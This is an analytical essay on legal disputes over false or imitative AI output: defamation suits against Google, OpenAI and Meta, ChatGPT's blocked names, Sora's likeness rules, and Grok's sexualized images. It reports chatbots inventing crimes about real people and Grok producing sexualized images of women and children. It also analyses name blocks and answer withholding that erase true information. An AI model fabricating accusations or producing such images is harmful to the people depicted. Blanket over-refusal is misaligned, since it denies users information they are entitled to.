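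According to PPC Land's account of the judgment in case 26 O 869/26, the publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on February 2. Google replied the same day that the email address couldn't process complaints and directed them to an online form, which they filled in. On February 10 a search still produced much the same accusations, and on February 24 Google asked for more information. The court issued its injunction on May 28.

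The court treated the Overview as Google's own statement because it was a structured new text rather than a list of links, Google alone controlled the system, and a simple search for the company's name didn't produce similar results. The judges also thought people need search engines to navigate the internet but can manage without AI Overviews.

This last reason seems weak. Some users may find a good summary more useful than ten links, and many may come to depend on it. The court's concern about leaving victims without a remedy is more convincing. Some of the accusations didn't appear on any cited web page, so the publishers had nobody else to sue over them. If Google were responsible only for obvious violations, and only after notice, there might be nobody responsible for a subtler falsehood that its system invented.

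Google also argued that the Digital Services Act protected it as a host of other people's content. The court disagreed because Google's own system had generated the text. Labeling the Overview as AI-generated didn't help Google either. The judges compared readers of an Overview to people who read only a newspaper's front page, and a publisher can't excuse a false headline by correcting it further down.

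The kind of warning that helped OpenAI in Georgia therefore did not help Google in Munich. Under the Munich court's approach, a developer avoids liability by preventing the false statement, and a quick response to complaints can only limit the damage. But the injunction may also encourage Google to withhold answers. It forbids Google to repeat specific accusations, and each violation can bring a fine of up to €250,000 or up to six months' detention for executives. Google could comply by showing no AI Overview for searches that combine the publishers' names with words such as "scam".

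Users would lose very little from that, because they would still see ordinary search results and the accusations were false anyway. But if Google did the same for every company, people checking a genuinely dishonest publisher would lose a useful summary. A chatbot that refuses to answer leaves its users with even less, because it shows no list of links.

The judgment is preliminary, and Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reports that Google plans to challenge it. Two earlier decisions also suggest that companies can be liable for false statements by their AI. In September 2025 a Frankfurt court rejected a complaint by plastic surgeons about an AI Overview on medical procedures, because the text wasn't false when read in full. PPC Land reports that the court still accepted that Google could be liable for an incorrect overview. The same month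 a Hamburg court issued an injunction against xAI after its chatbot Grok falsely stated on X that Campact, a German campaign group, received taxpayers' money.

Under the Frankfurt decision, a statement that looks wrong by itself can be accurate in context. That should reassure developers whose systems give long, qualified answers more than those whose products condense each answer into a sentence.

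German injunctions also suit people who mainly want to stop a false statement. Claimants don't have to prove a lost sale, and the publishers got their injunction less than four months after their lawyers first wrote to Google. A person of ordinary means with that goal may be better off suing in Munich than in Minnesota, although she would still need a lawyer and might have to pay some of Google's costs if she lost.

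There is less case law in other countries. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 but never did. In Canada, the musician Ashley MacIsaac filed a $1.5 million claim against Google in February 2026. According to TechHelp, he alleges that an AI Overview confused him with someone who had the same surname and falsely reported that he was a convicted sex offender. He says he learned about it when a First Nation canceled one of his concerts. No court has ruled on his claim.

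### How a complaint strengthens a later lawsuit

The Walters decision suggests that a public figure can't prove actual malice just by showing that a developer's employees knew its model sometimes invents things. Those employees usually haven't seen the particular falsehood before someone complains about it.

A letter can alert a developer's employees to a false statement by its chatbot. Suppose a senator's lawyer writes that the chatbot has invented a bribery conviction for the senator, and encloses court records to prove it. If the chatbot repeats the claim to a voter a month later, the senator can argue that employees knew it was false, could have prevented it and did nothing. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) makes this argument about Starbuck's complaints to Google. The relevant knowledge is the company's, so the plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the software knew anything.

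The letter helps only if it identifies the falsehood and reaches someone responsible for the system. The falsehood must also recur, and the senator must prove that somebody else saw it. A letter about an invented bribery conviction may not show that anyone knew about an invented assault. This could be a problem for Starbuck, whose case involves 22 statements with accusations ranging from stalking to a shooting. Keene may have a stronger case on this point, because he alleges that the false life sentence reappeared a year after he complained about it.

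When a newspaper accuses a politician of taking bribes, the politician's denial usually does little to prove actual malice, because guilty people also deny accusations and the reporter may have good sources. When a chatbot invents an accusation, there is no source, so an employee can often discover within minutes that nothing supports it. A specific complaint should therefore be stronger evidence of actual malice against a chatbot's developer than against a newspaper. It is weaker evidence in a case like Grybniak's, where the source exists and the dispute is over its content.

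Complaining to the developer can also increase what a plaintiff recovers. Walters couldn't seek punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant, because he had never made the required request for a retraction. A complaint also helps a private plaintiff, because a developer that ignores a clear warning looks careless. People therefore gain a good deal by finding a false statement about themselves early, saving a copy and writing to the company.

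Prominent people and businesses are more likely to do all this. Starbuck could get a Google employee's attention in a day with a post on X, and the Munich publishers had lawyers who kept dated records of their searches. The plaintiffs say neither complaint stopped the false statements, but both produced evidence that the developer knew about them. Someone who never learns why a landlord rejected her doesn't know of a statement to complain about, so she has no such evidence.

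The law of notice strengthens a developer's reason to block output about people who complain. It could also tempt a company to keep complaints from its engineers, so that nobody responsible for the model knows about the errors. Google objected that Starbuck's letters had reached its lawyers, not the engineers responsible for its AI. Judge Adams would not assume that the legal department had no responsibility for policing what the AI produced. If other judges take the same view, a company will gain little by keeping complaints within its legal department.

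### Who has sued

The table lists the people and companies discussed above whom an AI system allegedly accused of wrongdoing. The resources column includes only public information, since most plaintiffs' finances are private.

| Plaintiff | Prominence | Signs of resources | Provable loss | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Walters | National radio host | Two syndicated shows | None, by his own admission | Lost |
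| Robby Starbuck | National activist | Lawyers from three firms | Alleges distress, not yet proved | Suit proceeding |
| James Keene | Author with a TV series about him | Television producer | Amount not yet established | Part of suit proceeding |
| Jeffery Battle | Little known nationally | Unclear | Untested | Private arbitration |
| Wolf River Electric | Regional company | Established business | Canceled contracts, one for $150,000 | No ruling on the substance |
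| Sergii Grybniak | Known mainly for the SEC case | Founded a crypto company | Untested | Suits filed |
| Munich publishers | Medium-sized companies | Group with 12 imprints | Not needed for an injunction | Won, appeal planned |
| Ashley MacIsaac | Well-known musician | Performing career | Alleges a canceled concert | No ruling |

Most of these plaintiffs have an audience or a business, and none sued as a job applicant or a tenant. This fits the prediction that people with some prominence or money are more likely to discover false answers and do something about them. But eight plaintiffs are too few to show how much each factor matters. Journalists also pay more attention to suits by well-known people, so a count drawn from news coverage may miss suits by lesser-known people.

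Fame has made these suits harder to win. Walters, Starbuck and Keene all face or faced the actual malice rule, and none of them has evidence of lost business like Wolf River's. If developers protected people in proportion to their chance of winning a suit, they would worry most about small companies that lost customers over a false answer. But a famous plaintiff can be expensive to defend against even when he loses, as Walters did.

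The results so far can't show how often plaintiffs win. In February 2026, the law firm Quinn Emanuel reasonably wrote in *Defamation in the AI Era* that early results favored AI developers. Within seven months, Google had lost in Munich and failed to get either Starbuck's or Keene's suit dismissed entirely. The two American rulings only let the plaintiffs continue, so Google could still win both cases.

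The suits are also weak evidence about over-refusal. If a developer promptly blocked the name of someone who complained, that person would have much less reason to sue, and the complaint would probably never appear in court records. At most, the suits suggest that Google did not promptly block every name that appeared in a complaint, since Starbuck, Keene, Grybniak and the Munich publishers all say that the false statements continued after they complained.

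## Name blocks and product withdrawals after complaints

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke down whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer". Within days they had found five more names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Hood is the Australian mayor who threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023. His complaint never reached a court, but it is probably the best evidence that a legal threat can lead to a name block.

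### How ChatGPT's name block worked

The block involved two pieces of software, the model and a filter:

1. The model wrote an answer a fragment at a time, and the text appeared on the user's screen as it went along.
2. The filter compared the text with a list of names.
3. If it found a match, it ended the response and showed an error such as "I'm unable to produce a response."

The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024) compares ChatGPT's name blocks to the blunt if-then rules of an earlier era of computing. Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, wrote in an article reprinted in the Berkman Klein Center's *2024-2025 Update* (2025) that ChatGPT sometimes stopped just before his name and sometimes a couple of syllables into it. This suggests that the filter ran separately from the model. The filter seems to have checked answers as well as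 questions, since 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that ChatGPT failed even when a user typed the name backwards and asked it to reverse the letters.

The block protected these people only from ChatGPT's errors. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) reports that the names caused no trouble in OpenAI's API, which developers use to build their own products on its models. Another company's chatbot built on the same model could therefore still have spread errors about these people.

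### The six names

The evidence for why OpenAI blocked each name varies a lot:

| Name | Who he is | Likeliest reason for the block | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | Australian mayor | Legal threat | Strong |
| Guido Scorza | Italian data-protection regulator | Data-protection request | Fairly strong |
| Jonathan Turley | US law professor and commentator | Public complaint | Moderate |
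| Jonathan Zittrain | US law professor | OpenAI's own spot check | Strong |
| David Mayer | Unclear, since many people have the name | Mistake | OpenAI's word only |
| David Faber | US television news anchor | No known reason | None |

ChatGPT had falsely stated that Hood was guilty in a foreign bribery case, but he had worked at the company involved and reported the bribes. Fortune (2023) reports that members of the public told him about the error. His lawyers gave OpenAI 28 days to fix it, and according to Ars Technica, the company agreed within that time to filter out the false statements. About a month after the legal threat, a Techdirt reader noticed that ChatGPT failed when Hood's name came up.

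OpenAI doesn't comment on individual cases, so the evidence linking Hood's complaint to the block is mainly the timing, which is hard to explain any other way. Hood had objected to one false story, but OpenAI blocked his whole name, as expected from the blocking rule described earlier.

Scorza, who publicized his request that OpenAI stop using his personal data, sat on the board of the Italian authority that had temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023. Few people were better placed to make OpenAI take a privacy request seriously, so his case is a poor guide to how the company would respond to an ordinary Italian.

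Turley never threatened to sue, but in April 2023 he wrote that ChatGPT had accused him of sexually harassing someone on a trip to Alaska with law students. The trip never happened, and the chatbot cited a Washington Post article that didn't exist. In *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, Turley (2024) says OpenAI never contacted him, and that for more than a year people who asked ChatGPT about him got an error. OpenAI may have blocked his name because of his complaint, the press coverage of it, or concern about what a well-known lawyer might do next.

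It isn't clear whom OpenAI might have wanted to protect by blocking the name David Mayer. Some users suspected that the environmentalist David Mayer de Rothschild had requested the block, but he told the Guardian he had not. Others pointed to a theater historian in Manchester who died in 2023. An OpenAI spokesperson said that one of the company's tools had flagged the name by mistake, and the company lifted the block in early December 2024. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* suggests that Faber might have made a data-protection request, but this is only a guess.

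### The dispute over what the names show

Ars Technica and Techdirt disagreed about how much anyone knew about the name blocks. Ars Technica said in its headline that it knew why the names broke ChatGPT. It traced the filter to Hood's threat and thought the other names were probably added because of complaints too. Techdirt replied that this was the same speculation everyone else was offering. Benj Edwards, who wrote the Ars Technica article, answered in the comments that OpenAI reads his articles and had not disputed his account.

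A company's silence is weak confirmation, especially when the company avoids discussing individual cases. But Edwards was right about the filter itself. Two weeks later, Zittrain reported that OpenAI had told him the filter was a patch from early 2023, and that the company had blocked a tiny number of names because of privacy requests or persistent hallucinations.

Edwards was wrong to extend the explanation to everyone on the list, because Zittrain had never complained. OpenAI told Zittrain that around 2023 it had checked what ChatGPT said about a few professors and added his name because of what it found. Techdirt made a similar mistake in its headline, which described the blocks as a way to avoid nuisance threats.

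Zittrain's case also weakens the evidence about Turley, because Turley may have been another of the professors OpenAI checked. But OpenAI may have started checking professors because of the publicity about Turley. If so, one person's complaint led the company to block somebody who hadn't complained and didn't want to be blocked.

Lawsuits didn't reliably produce blocks, either. Ars Technica tested the name of Mark Walters, a radio host who was suing OpenAI at the time, and ChatGPT answered normally. The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI cited work by both Turley and Zittrain, but 404 Media found that ChatGPT would discuss other writers cited in the suit.

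A seventh case fits the pattern better. Alexander Hanff, a privacy campaigner, found in 2023 that ChatGPT was telling people he was dead, and asked OpenAI to erase his data. Binns and Edwards (2024) report in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* that, by Hanff's account, OpenAI responded by putting a filter on his name. He then demanded that OpenAI delete the models entirely, which it apparently did not do.

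The known cases give some support to the prediction that blocks fall mainly on moderately known people who complain. Hood, Scorza, Turley and Hanff all complained, and none of them is famous enough for a block to reduce OpenAI's traffic much. But users found the names by guessing, and they presumably guessed people they had heard of. If OpenAI had also blocked a nurse's name after a private request, nobody would have thought to test it. The list is therefore weak evidence that only prominent people get blocks, though it is decent evidence that complaints can lead to them.

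It is unclear whether any of the blocks remain in 2026. OpenAI told Zittrain in late 2024 that a more refined system was on its to-do list. The latest published test seems to be from April 2025, when the conservative advocacy group MRC Free Speech America (2025) found that ChatGPT still wouldn't discuss Turley. The group also asked several times whether ChatGPT was forbidden to talk about him and got the same error. The question contained his name and would have set off the filter anyway, so the error doesn't show that OpenAI was hiding its reasons.

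### What the blocks cost

The over-refusal in Hood's case was especially unfortunate because voters who asked ChatGPT about him couldn't learn from it that he had exposed corruption.

A block on a name can also distort answers about other topics. When Zittrain asked who had founded the Berkman Klein Center, a research center at Harvard, ChatGPT named two of his colleagues but left out Zittrain, who was also a founder. It produced the error only when he pressed for more. Someone who stopped at the first answer would not have known that a founder was missing.

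Blocking a name also harms other people who share it. Ars Technica estimates that hundreds or thousands of people may be called David Mayer, and gives the example of a teacher who can't get help with a class list because one student has that name. A website owner could also keep ChatGPT from processing a page by adding a blocked name to it, even if the page had nothing to do with that person.

The Manchester historian had already suffered from this kind of matching. The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024) reports that a Chechen rebel on a terror watch list had used "David Mayer" as an alias. The historian's bank transactions were frozen and his travel plans disrupted for years. OpenAI wouldn't say whether his story was connected to the block.

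Neither Turley nor Zittrain received any notice. Turley told the Times that it was chilling for academics to be falsely accused and then "effectively erased". He has suggested that people might need a right to be known, alongside the European right to be forgotten. Such a right could go too far if it required a company to discuss everybody, but requiring companies to tell people about a block and let them object would be a much smaller demand.

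Zittrain wants companies to disclose interventions like these and cites the Lumen archive as a precedent. A public list of blocked names would draw attention to people who had asked for privacy, but OpenAI could avoid this by notifying each person privately and publishing only the number of blocks and the reasons for them. Researchers could then at least tell whether most blocks followed legal threats, privacy requests or the company's own tests.

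Despite these costs, Turley may still be better off left out of the model's answers than falsely accused in them, and some people may prefer to be left out. The strongest objection is to how long OpenAI kept the blocks. An emergency measure from early 2023 was still stopping answers about Turley two years later.

### Why a block doesn't correct the falsehood

The filter stops answers without changing the model's parameters. If ChatGPT was likely to associate Hood with a bribery conviction before the block, the same model remained just as likely to afterwards. The error could still appear in an answer that described him without using his name. This is why Binns and Edwards call filters a surface-level measure.

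Unlike filters, some methods change the model itself. A developer can retrain it without the offending documents, which is expensive, or use "unlearning" techniques to try to remove a document's influence without starting again. A third method, knowledge editing, involves finding the parts of the model that produce a particular association and adjusting them. In one experiment, researchers changed a model's answer about where the Eiffel Tower is, and the change held even when the question described the tower without naming it.

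All three methods can make the model worse at other things, and in 2024 Binns and Edwards thought unlearning and editing were still too immature to rely on. They expected unlearning to damage a model significantly if hundreds of thousands of people asked for it. It should be easiest for people who appear in only a few documents, and they suggest it suits people who are well known enough for a model to discuss but don't appear everywhere. Hood would fit that description, so OpenAI may have blocked the name of someone whose record would be among the easier ones to correct.

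Fortune (2024) reports that noyb, a privacy group founded by the Austrian activist Max Schrems, complained to Austria's data-protection regulator in April 2024 because ChatGPT kept getting a public figure's date of birth wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said that it couldn't correct the date, and that it couldn't block the date without blocking everything else about the person.

A name block can also stay in place after a model has stopped making the false claim. Between early 2023 and late 2024, OpenAI released new models and gave ChatGPT the ability to search the web. The newer versions might have described Hood correctly, but users couldn't find out because the filter blocked his name whether or not the answer was true. A developer that uses name blocks should at least retest each name when it releases a new model.

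### What less prominent people obtained

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and gone to prison for 21 years. The story was false, but it got his hometown and number of sons right. He complained to OpenAI. According to the complaint noyb (2025) filed for him with Norway's regulator, the company replied with a "template-answer".

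Noyb asked the regulator to make OpenAI delete the output and adjust the model so that it produced accurate results about Holmen. It also suggested a fine. A filter alone would not satisfy the request for accuracy. OpenAI said it was still reviewing the case, according to The Decoder. The regulator doesn't seem to have published a decision.

The Decoder couldn't reproduce the answer in his complaint with ChatGPT or four other chatbots. ChatGPT could still have given it, because the same question can produce different answers and OpenAI had since updated the system. Earlier messages could have influenced the answer, and noyb released only a screenshot, not the full conversation, although it says that ChatGPT's memory feature was off.

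That update may have helped Holmen more than his complaint did. According to the complaint, ChatGPT had become less likely to repeat the story because it could now search the web. If so, a general improvement helped an ordinary person without a lawyer's letter or any loss of true information about him. But he had no control over when it came, and the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* reports that he still fears someone could read the answer and believe it.

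Holmen would have had difficulty suing for defamation because he doesn't know whether anyone else received the answer. He still had a claim under data-protection law, and noyb represented him. Hood was in a stronger position because other people had already seen the false claim about him, and his lawyers could describe the damage to his reputation as an elected official. Hood got a filter within weeks, while Holmen got a template reply. That difference is consistent with uneven protection, but the difference in their evidence could also explain some of it.

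Martin Bernklau, a journalist in the German city of Tübingen, had covered criminal trials for years. In 2024 he asked Microsoft's Copilot chatbot about himself, and it falsely described him as a child abuser, an escaped psychiatric patient and a con man who preyed on widows. It had apparently confused him with defendants in cases he had reported on. It also gave out his address and phone number.

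Bernklau filed a criminal complaint, but prosecutors rejected it because no person had written the accusations. He then went to the Bavarian data-protection authority, which contacted Microsoft. This got Microsoft to act, but the German broadcaster SWR reported that the false claims returned within days of disappearing. Robby Starbuck and James Keene, who are much better known, say that Google's errors about them also came back, so Bernklau's lack of fame is not the only explanation.

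### Google's withdrawal of Gemma

A developer can also respond by withdrawing the product. On October 30, 2025, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican US senator from Tennessee, wrote to Google's chief executive about Gemma, a family of models that developers can download and run themselves. When asked whether Blackburn had ever been accused of rape, Gemma had invented an accusation by a state trooper, dated it to a 1987 election campaign and supplied links that didn't support it. Blackburn said that no such accusation existed and that the campaign year was also wrong.

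Within two days, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people could try its models without installing anything. Google said that non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions and that it had never intended the model for consumers. It didn't attribute the removal to the letter, but the timing makes it very likely that the letter contributed. Starbuck's lawsuit, filed about a week earlier, also included complaints about Gemma, so it may have added to the pressure.

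Blackburn could put pressure on Google without threatening a defamation suit, because a senator can call hearings, question executives in public and propose laws that affect the whole company. In her letter, she told Google to shut Gemma down until the company could control it. Gemma's withdrawal is therefore better evidence of the effect of political power than of defamation law.

Unlike a name block, withdrawing Gemma from AI Studio gave people who had never complained the same protection as Blackburn. It also affected more users, because everyone lost access to Gemma there, including people who only wanted to test its writing or translation. But developers could still reach the model through Google's programming interface, and anyone who had downloaded it could keep using it. Like ChatGPT's name block, the withdrawal limited who could easily see the falsehood but did not remove it from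 the model.

### Meta's settlement with Robby Starbuck

In August 2024, while campaigning against diversity programs at Harley-Davidson, Starbuck learned that Meta's chatbot had falsely linked him to the January 6 riot. His lawyers contacted the company, but he says the false statements continued, and in April 2025 he sued for more than $5 million. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, publicly apologized and admitted that the company's earlier fix hadn't dealt with the underlying problem.

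Meta and Starbuck settled that August without disclosing financial terms. Meta agreed that Starbuck would advise it on reducing ideological and political bias in its AI, and they said in a joint statement that the company had made progress on accuracy and bias since it began talking to him. Starbuck sued Google later, so that case can't explain Meta's decision.

Correcting false statements about Starbuck repairs the harm he sued over, while letting him advise Meta on political bias could affect how its chatbot answers millions of people about subjects such as diversity programs. His advice might help Meta find real errors about conservatives that its staff had missed. But he is an activist with strong views on those subjects, and people who disagree with him didn't get the same role by suing. Without knowing what he recommended and what Meta changed, it is impossible to tell whether the settlement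 made the chatbot more accurate or just more favorable to his side.

Meta also had reasons to make this agreement besides the risk of losing in court. In July 2025, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to buy only AI models that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. An agreement with a prominent conservative could help Meta politically even if his lawsuit was weak. The lawsuit led to the negotiations, but Starbuck's political influence may explain why he got an advisory role.

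## Controls on likenesses, voices and characters

An AI-generated video of an actor selling insurance can be unlawful even if it doesn't harm her reputation. Disputes over images, video and speech are mostly about imitation, which involves different laws from defamation. The changes that followed these disputes are also better documented than name blocks, because several companies announced what they changed and when.

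### Who controls a face, a voice or a character

Most US states recognize a right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity, including their name, face and voice. It can cover imitations. After the singer Bette Midler declined to perform in a Ford commercial, the advertising agency hired one of her former backup singers to copy her, and in 1988 a federal appeals court ruled that Midler could sue. But the court limited its rule to deliberately imitating a distinctive, widely known voice to sell a product, so the rule doesn't cover people whose voices are distinctive but not widely known.

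Copyright protects distinctive fictional characters such as Darth Vader, but not a real person's face or voice. The owner of such a character is often a large company with a legal department.

The money at stake also differs. California lets any living person sue over commercial use of their likeness, but someone who can't show a financial loss may get as little as $750. The winner can recover legal fees, but a person suing must first find a lawyer willing to take the case. A US copyright owner who registered a film in time can seek up to $150,000 for willful infringement without proving any loss, so a studio with 100 such films could threaten a developer with a $15 million claim. Working actors can get help from SAG-AFTRA, the American performers' union, but most people have no organization to help them protect their likenesses.

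### What companies changed after complaints

| Complaint | Product change | Who gained protection |
|---|---|---|
| Scarlett Johansson, May 2024 | OpenAI paused ChatGPT's Sky voice | Johansson |
| Disney, September 2025 | Character.AI removed Disney characters | Disney |
| Film studios, October 2025 | OpenAI promised an opt-in system for characters in Sora | All character owners |
| Estate of Martin Luther King Jr., October 2025 | OpenAI blocked Sora videos of King and let other estates ask for the same | King, and other dead people on request |
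| Bryan Cranston and SAG-AFTRA, October 2025 | OpenAI strengthened Sora's safeguards | Living people generally |
| Disney, December 2025 | Google's Gemini began refusing requests for Disney characters | Disney |
| Disney, Paramount and others, February 2026 | ByteDance promised stronger safeguards in Seedance | Potentially everyone |

The dispute over ChatGPT's Sky voice has the clearest dates. In September 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Scarlett Johansson, who had played an AI assistant in the film *Her*, to voice ChatGPT. She declined, and OpenAI launched five voices that month, including Sky. Altman contacted her team again on May 10, 2024, three days before OpenAI presented GPT-4o. Many people who heard the demonstration thought the voice was hers. According to OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024), the company began discussing Sky with her team on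 May 15 and paused the voice on May 19 "out of respect for her concerns".

NPR (2024) reports that Johansson's lawyers had sent OpenAI two letters asking how it developed the voice. They hadn't sued. OpenAI's statement shows that her complaint caused the change, but not how much was due to the legal threat and how much to the embarrassment, which Altman had made worse by posting the single word "her" on the day of the demonstration.

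Johansson's legal claim may have been weak. The Washington Post's *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show* describes early recordings in which another actress's natural voice sounds identical to Sky. That actress's agent said OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or the film to the actress. If so, deliberate imitation would be hard to prove, although Altman's two offers and his post would have helped Johansson's lawyers.

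The pause also hurt the other actress, who had done nothing wrong by speaking in her own voice. She may have lost income as well as an audience, because OpenAI had promised to pay its voice actors for as long as it used their voices.

### Sora's three sets of rules

OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making and sharing AI videos, on September 30, 2025. The app treated living people, dead people and fictional characters differently.

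A living person had to opt in by recording a video of themselves from several angles and choosing who could use their likeness. But TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails* reports that users could generate Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*, even though he had never agreed. He told his union, SAG-AFTRA, and on October 20 OpenAI expressed regret in a joint statement with Cranston, the union and major talent agencies (SAG-AFTRA, 2025). OpenAI also said it had strengthened the safeguards.

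Cranston's complaint probably also helped people who hadn't complained. He had found a failure in a rule meant to protect everyone, so the natural fix was to enforce it, which could help an actor with no agent as much as it helped Cranston.

Sora had no such rule for dead people. Users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store and fleeing the police. On October 16, after his estate complained, OpenAI blocked new videos of him and said other estates could request the same. NPR's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* lists Princess Diana, Kurt Cobain and Malcolm X among the others users had been able to depict. Zelda Williams had publicly asked people to stop sending her videos of her father, the actor Robin Williams.

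King's estate has experience with disputes like this, having sued CBS in the 1990s over the network's use of his "I Have a Dream" speech. Kristelia García, a law professor at Georgetown, told NPR that publicity and defamation laws vary by state and may not cover deepfakes, so there could be "little legal downside" for OpenAI in waiting until someone complained. The resulting system worked best for dead people whose heirs were organized and attentive.

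Sora's policy on characters changed fastest. At launch, OpenAI expected studios to opt out if they didn't want their characters used. On October 3, after the film industry objected, Altman promised the characters' owners control closer to the opt-in system for living people. OpenAI later said it would block well-known characters on Sora's public feed, according to NPR (2025). A little-known cartoonist may hold the same kind of copyright as Disney, but a filter for well-known characters wouldn't cover her characters.

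### Disney's demands and the Seedance dispute

In September 2025, Disney wrote to Character.AI, a service where users create chatbots that play characters. It objected to copyright infringement and to chatbots that had sexually exploitative conversations while posing as its characters. Character.AI removed many of these chatbots. Removing a chatbot that plays a Disney princess addresses the copyright complaint, but a child could have the same conversation with an original character. The sexual conversations were the more serious harm, and preventing them would require a rule about what any chatbot can discuss with children.

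In December 2025, Disney sent Google a letter accusing it of infringing Disney's copyrights on a massive scale. Google took down some AI-generated videos from YouTube, and by late January 2026 Gemini was refusing to draw Disney characters that it had drawn before. The timing makes it very likely that the letter was the cause.

The day after sending that letter, Disney announced that it would license more than 200 characters to OpenAI for use in Sora. The agreement excluded actors' faces and voices. Disney evidently accepted AI versions of its characters as long as it could decide who made them and on what terms, which is the control copyright is meant to provide. A developer that blocks a studio's characters may therefore be protecting its business more than preventing harm.

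Several studios objected to Seedance 2.0, a video model from ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. In February 2026 the model produced very realistic clips, including one of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt. Disney sent ByteDance a demand on February 13, and Paramount soon did the same. On February 16 ByteDance promised to strengthen its safeguards for copyrighted material and likenesses. When it added the model to its video editor CapCut the next month, it said the app would not make videos from images containing real faces.

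ByteDance's ban on all faces protects ordinary people, such as teachers, as well as celebrities like Tom Cruise, even though studios with valuable films made most of the complaints. It also stops people from animating photos of themselves. ByteDance could have checked for consent instead, as Sora did with its recordings, but a complete ban is simpler to enforce.

### Opting in and opting out

OpenAI's earlier image generator, DALL·E 3, refused requests that named a public figure. In March 2025 the company loosened this rule for its new GPT-4o image generator, which could depict adult public figures unless they opted out. OpenAI explained that it didn't want to decide who was important enough to deserve a block. Public figures still had legal rights, so this is decent evidence that legal exposure doesn't always make models more restrictive.

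An opt-out list asks a lot of the people it protects:

- They have to know that the model can depict them.
- They have to know that the list exists and find out how to join it.
- They have to show that the request really comes from them or their representative.
- They have to do the same for every other developer with a similar system.

A film star's agent can do all this in an afternoon. A city councilor may be well known enough for a model to draw her but have nobody who follows changes in OpenAI's policies, so she may first hear of the list after a fake photograph of her has spread.

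A list of names is even less useful for protecting private people. A model usually can't draw an unknown person from her name alone, so the main danger is that someone will upload her photograph. To block that, the filter would have to recognize her face, so she would have to give the company a picture of it, which many people would reasonably refuse to do.

An opt-in system protects people who have never heard of it, provided that the developer can tell when a video shows a real person. But it also treats silence as a refusal, so a comedian would need a prime minister's permission to make a video mocking him. The prime ministers who most deserve mockery are probably especially unlikely to give permission.

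### The Grok images

The worst known failure to protect private people from AI imitation began in late December 2025, when users of the social network X started asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women and children in photographs. Interest rose sharply after Musk posted a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini on December 31. Over the next nine days, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before.

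Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, conservatively estimate that Grok made 1.8 million sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a broader definition that included swimwear and estimated about three million sexualized images of men, women and children. It found 101 sexualized images of children in a sample of 20,000, which suggests more than 23,000 in total. Some of the victims were actresses, musicians and influencers, but others appeared to be ordinary users.

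The order of events helps to show who moved the company:

- January 3: X blamed users for illegal images and threatened to suspend them, but announced no fix to Grok, as Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reports.
- January 8: X limited Grok's image tools there to paying users.
- January 10 and 11: Indonesia and then Malaysia blocked Grok.
- January 12: Ofcom, the British media regulator, announced an investigation.
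- January 14: California's attorney general announced another. Later that day X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes.
- January 15: Ashley St. Clair, a writer and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI.

Victims had been complaining publicly since at least January 5. St. Clair alleges that her public and private requests failed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). X introduced its main restrictions a day before she sued, after governments had blocked Grok and opened investigations. Regulators therefore seem to have had more influence than individual victims, although bad publicity and the fear of lawsuits may have contributed.

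X said it would block users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal" (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). X's statement is unusually direct evidence that the law determined what a model would produce. The restriction also meant that a woman's protection depended on where the user was, which she couldn't know or control.

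The restrictions left large gaps. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's own app and website still allowed users to make sexual images in private. Fortune (2026) quotes St. Clair as saying in late January that people were still producing images of her there. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that found explicit material still on the platform.

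Fame did little to protect women from Grok. St. Clair had an audience, a lawyer and a personal connection to the company's owner, and she still couldn't stop the images. Uneven protection is easier to see when comparing kinds of claims. Gemini stopped drawing Disney's characters within about two months of a letter, while women who objected to fake sexual images of themselves were still fighting in court months later. But these cases involve different companies, and xAI had marketed Grok as willing to do what its competitors refused, so Google might have responded to these women much faster.

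### Lawsuits over Grok

Suing xAI has been slow and unpleasant for four people who say Grok made sexualized images of them. They brought a proposed class action in California, and KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* reports that they had to fight to keep the case there and to keep their names out of it. In July 2026 a judge let them use pseudonyms because their fear of retaliation was reasonable, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. In September xAI failed to get the case paused or moved to Texas.

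xAI also sued St. Clair, accusing her of breaking its terms of service by suing in New York, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*. A company is entitled to enforce its contracts, but someone with less money or a greater fear of publicity might give up. None of these rulings decides whether xAI is liable for the images.

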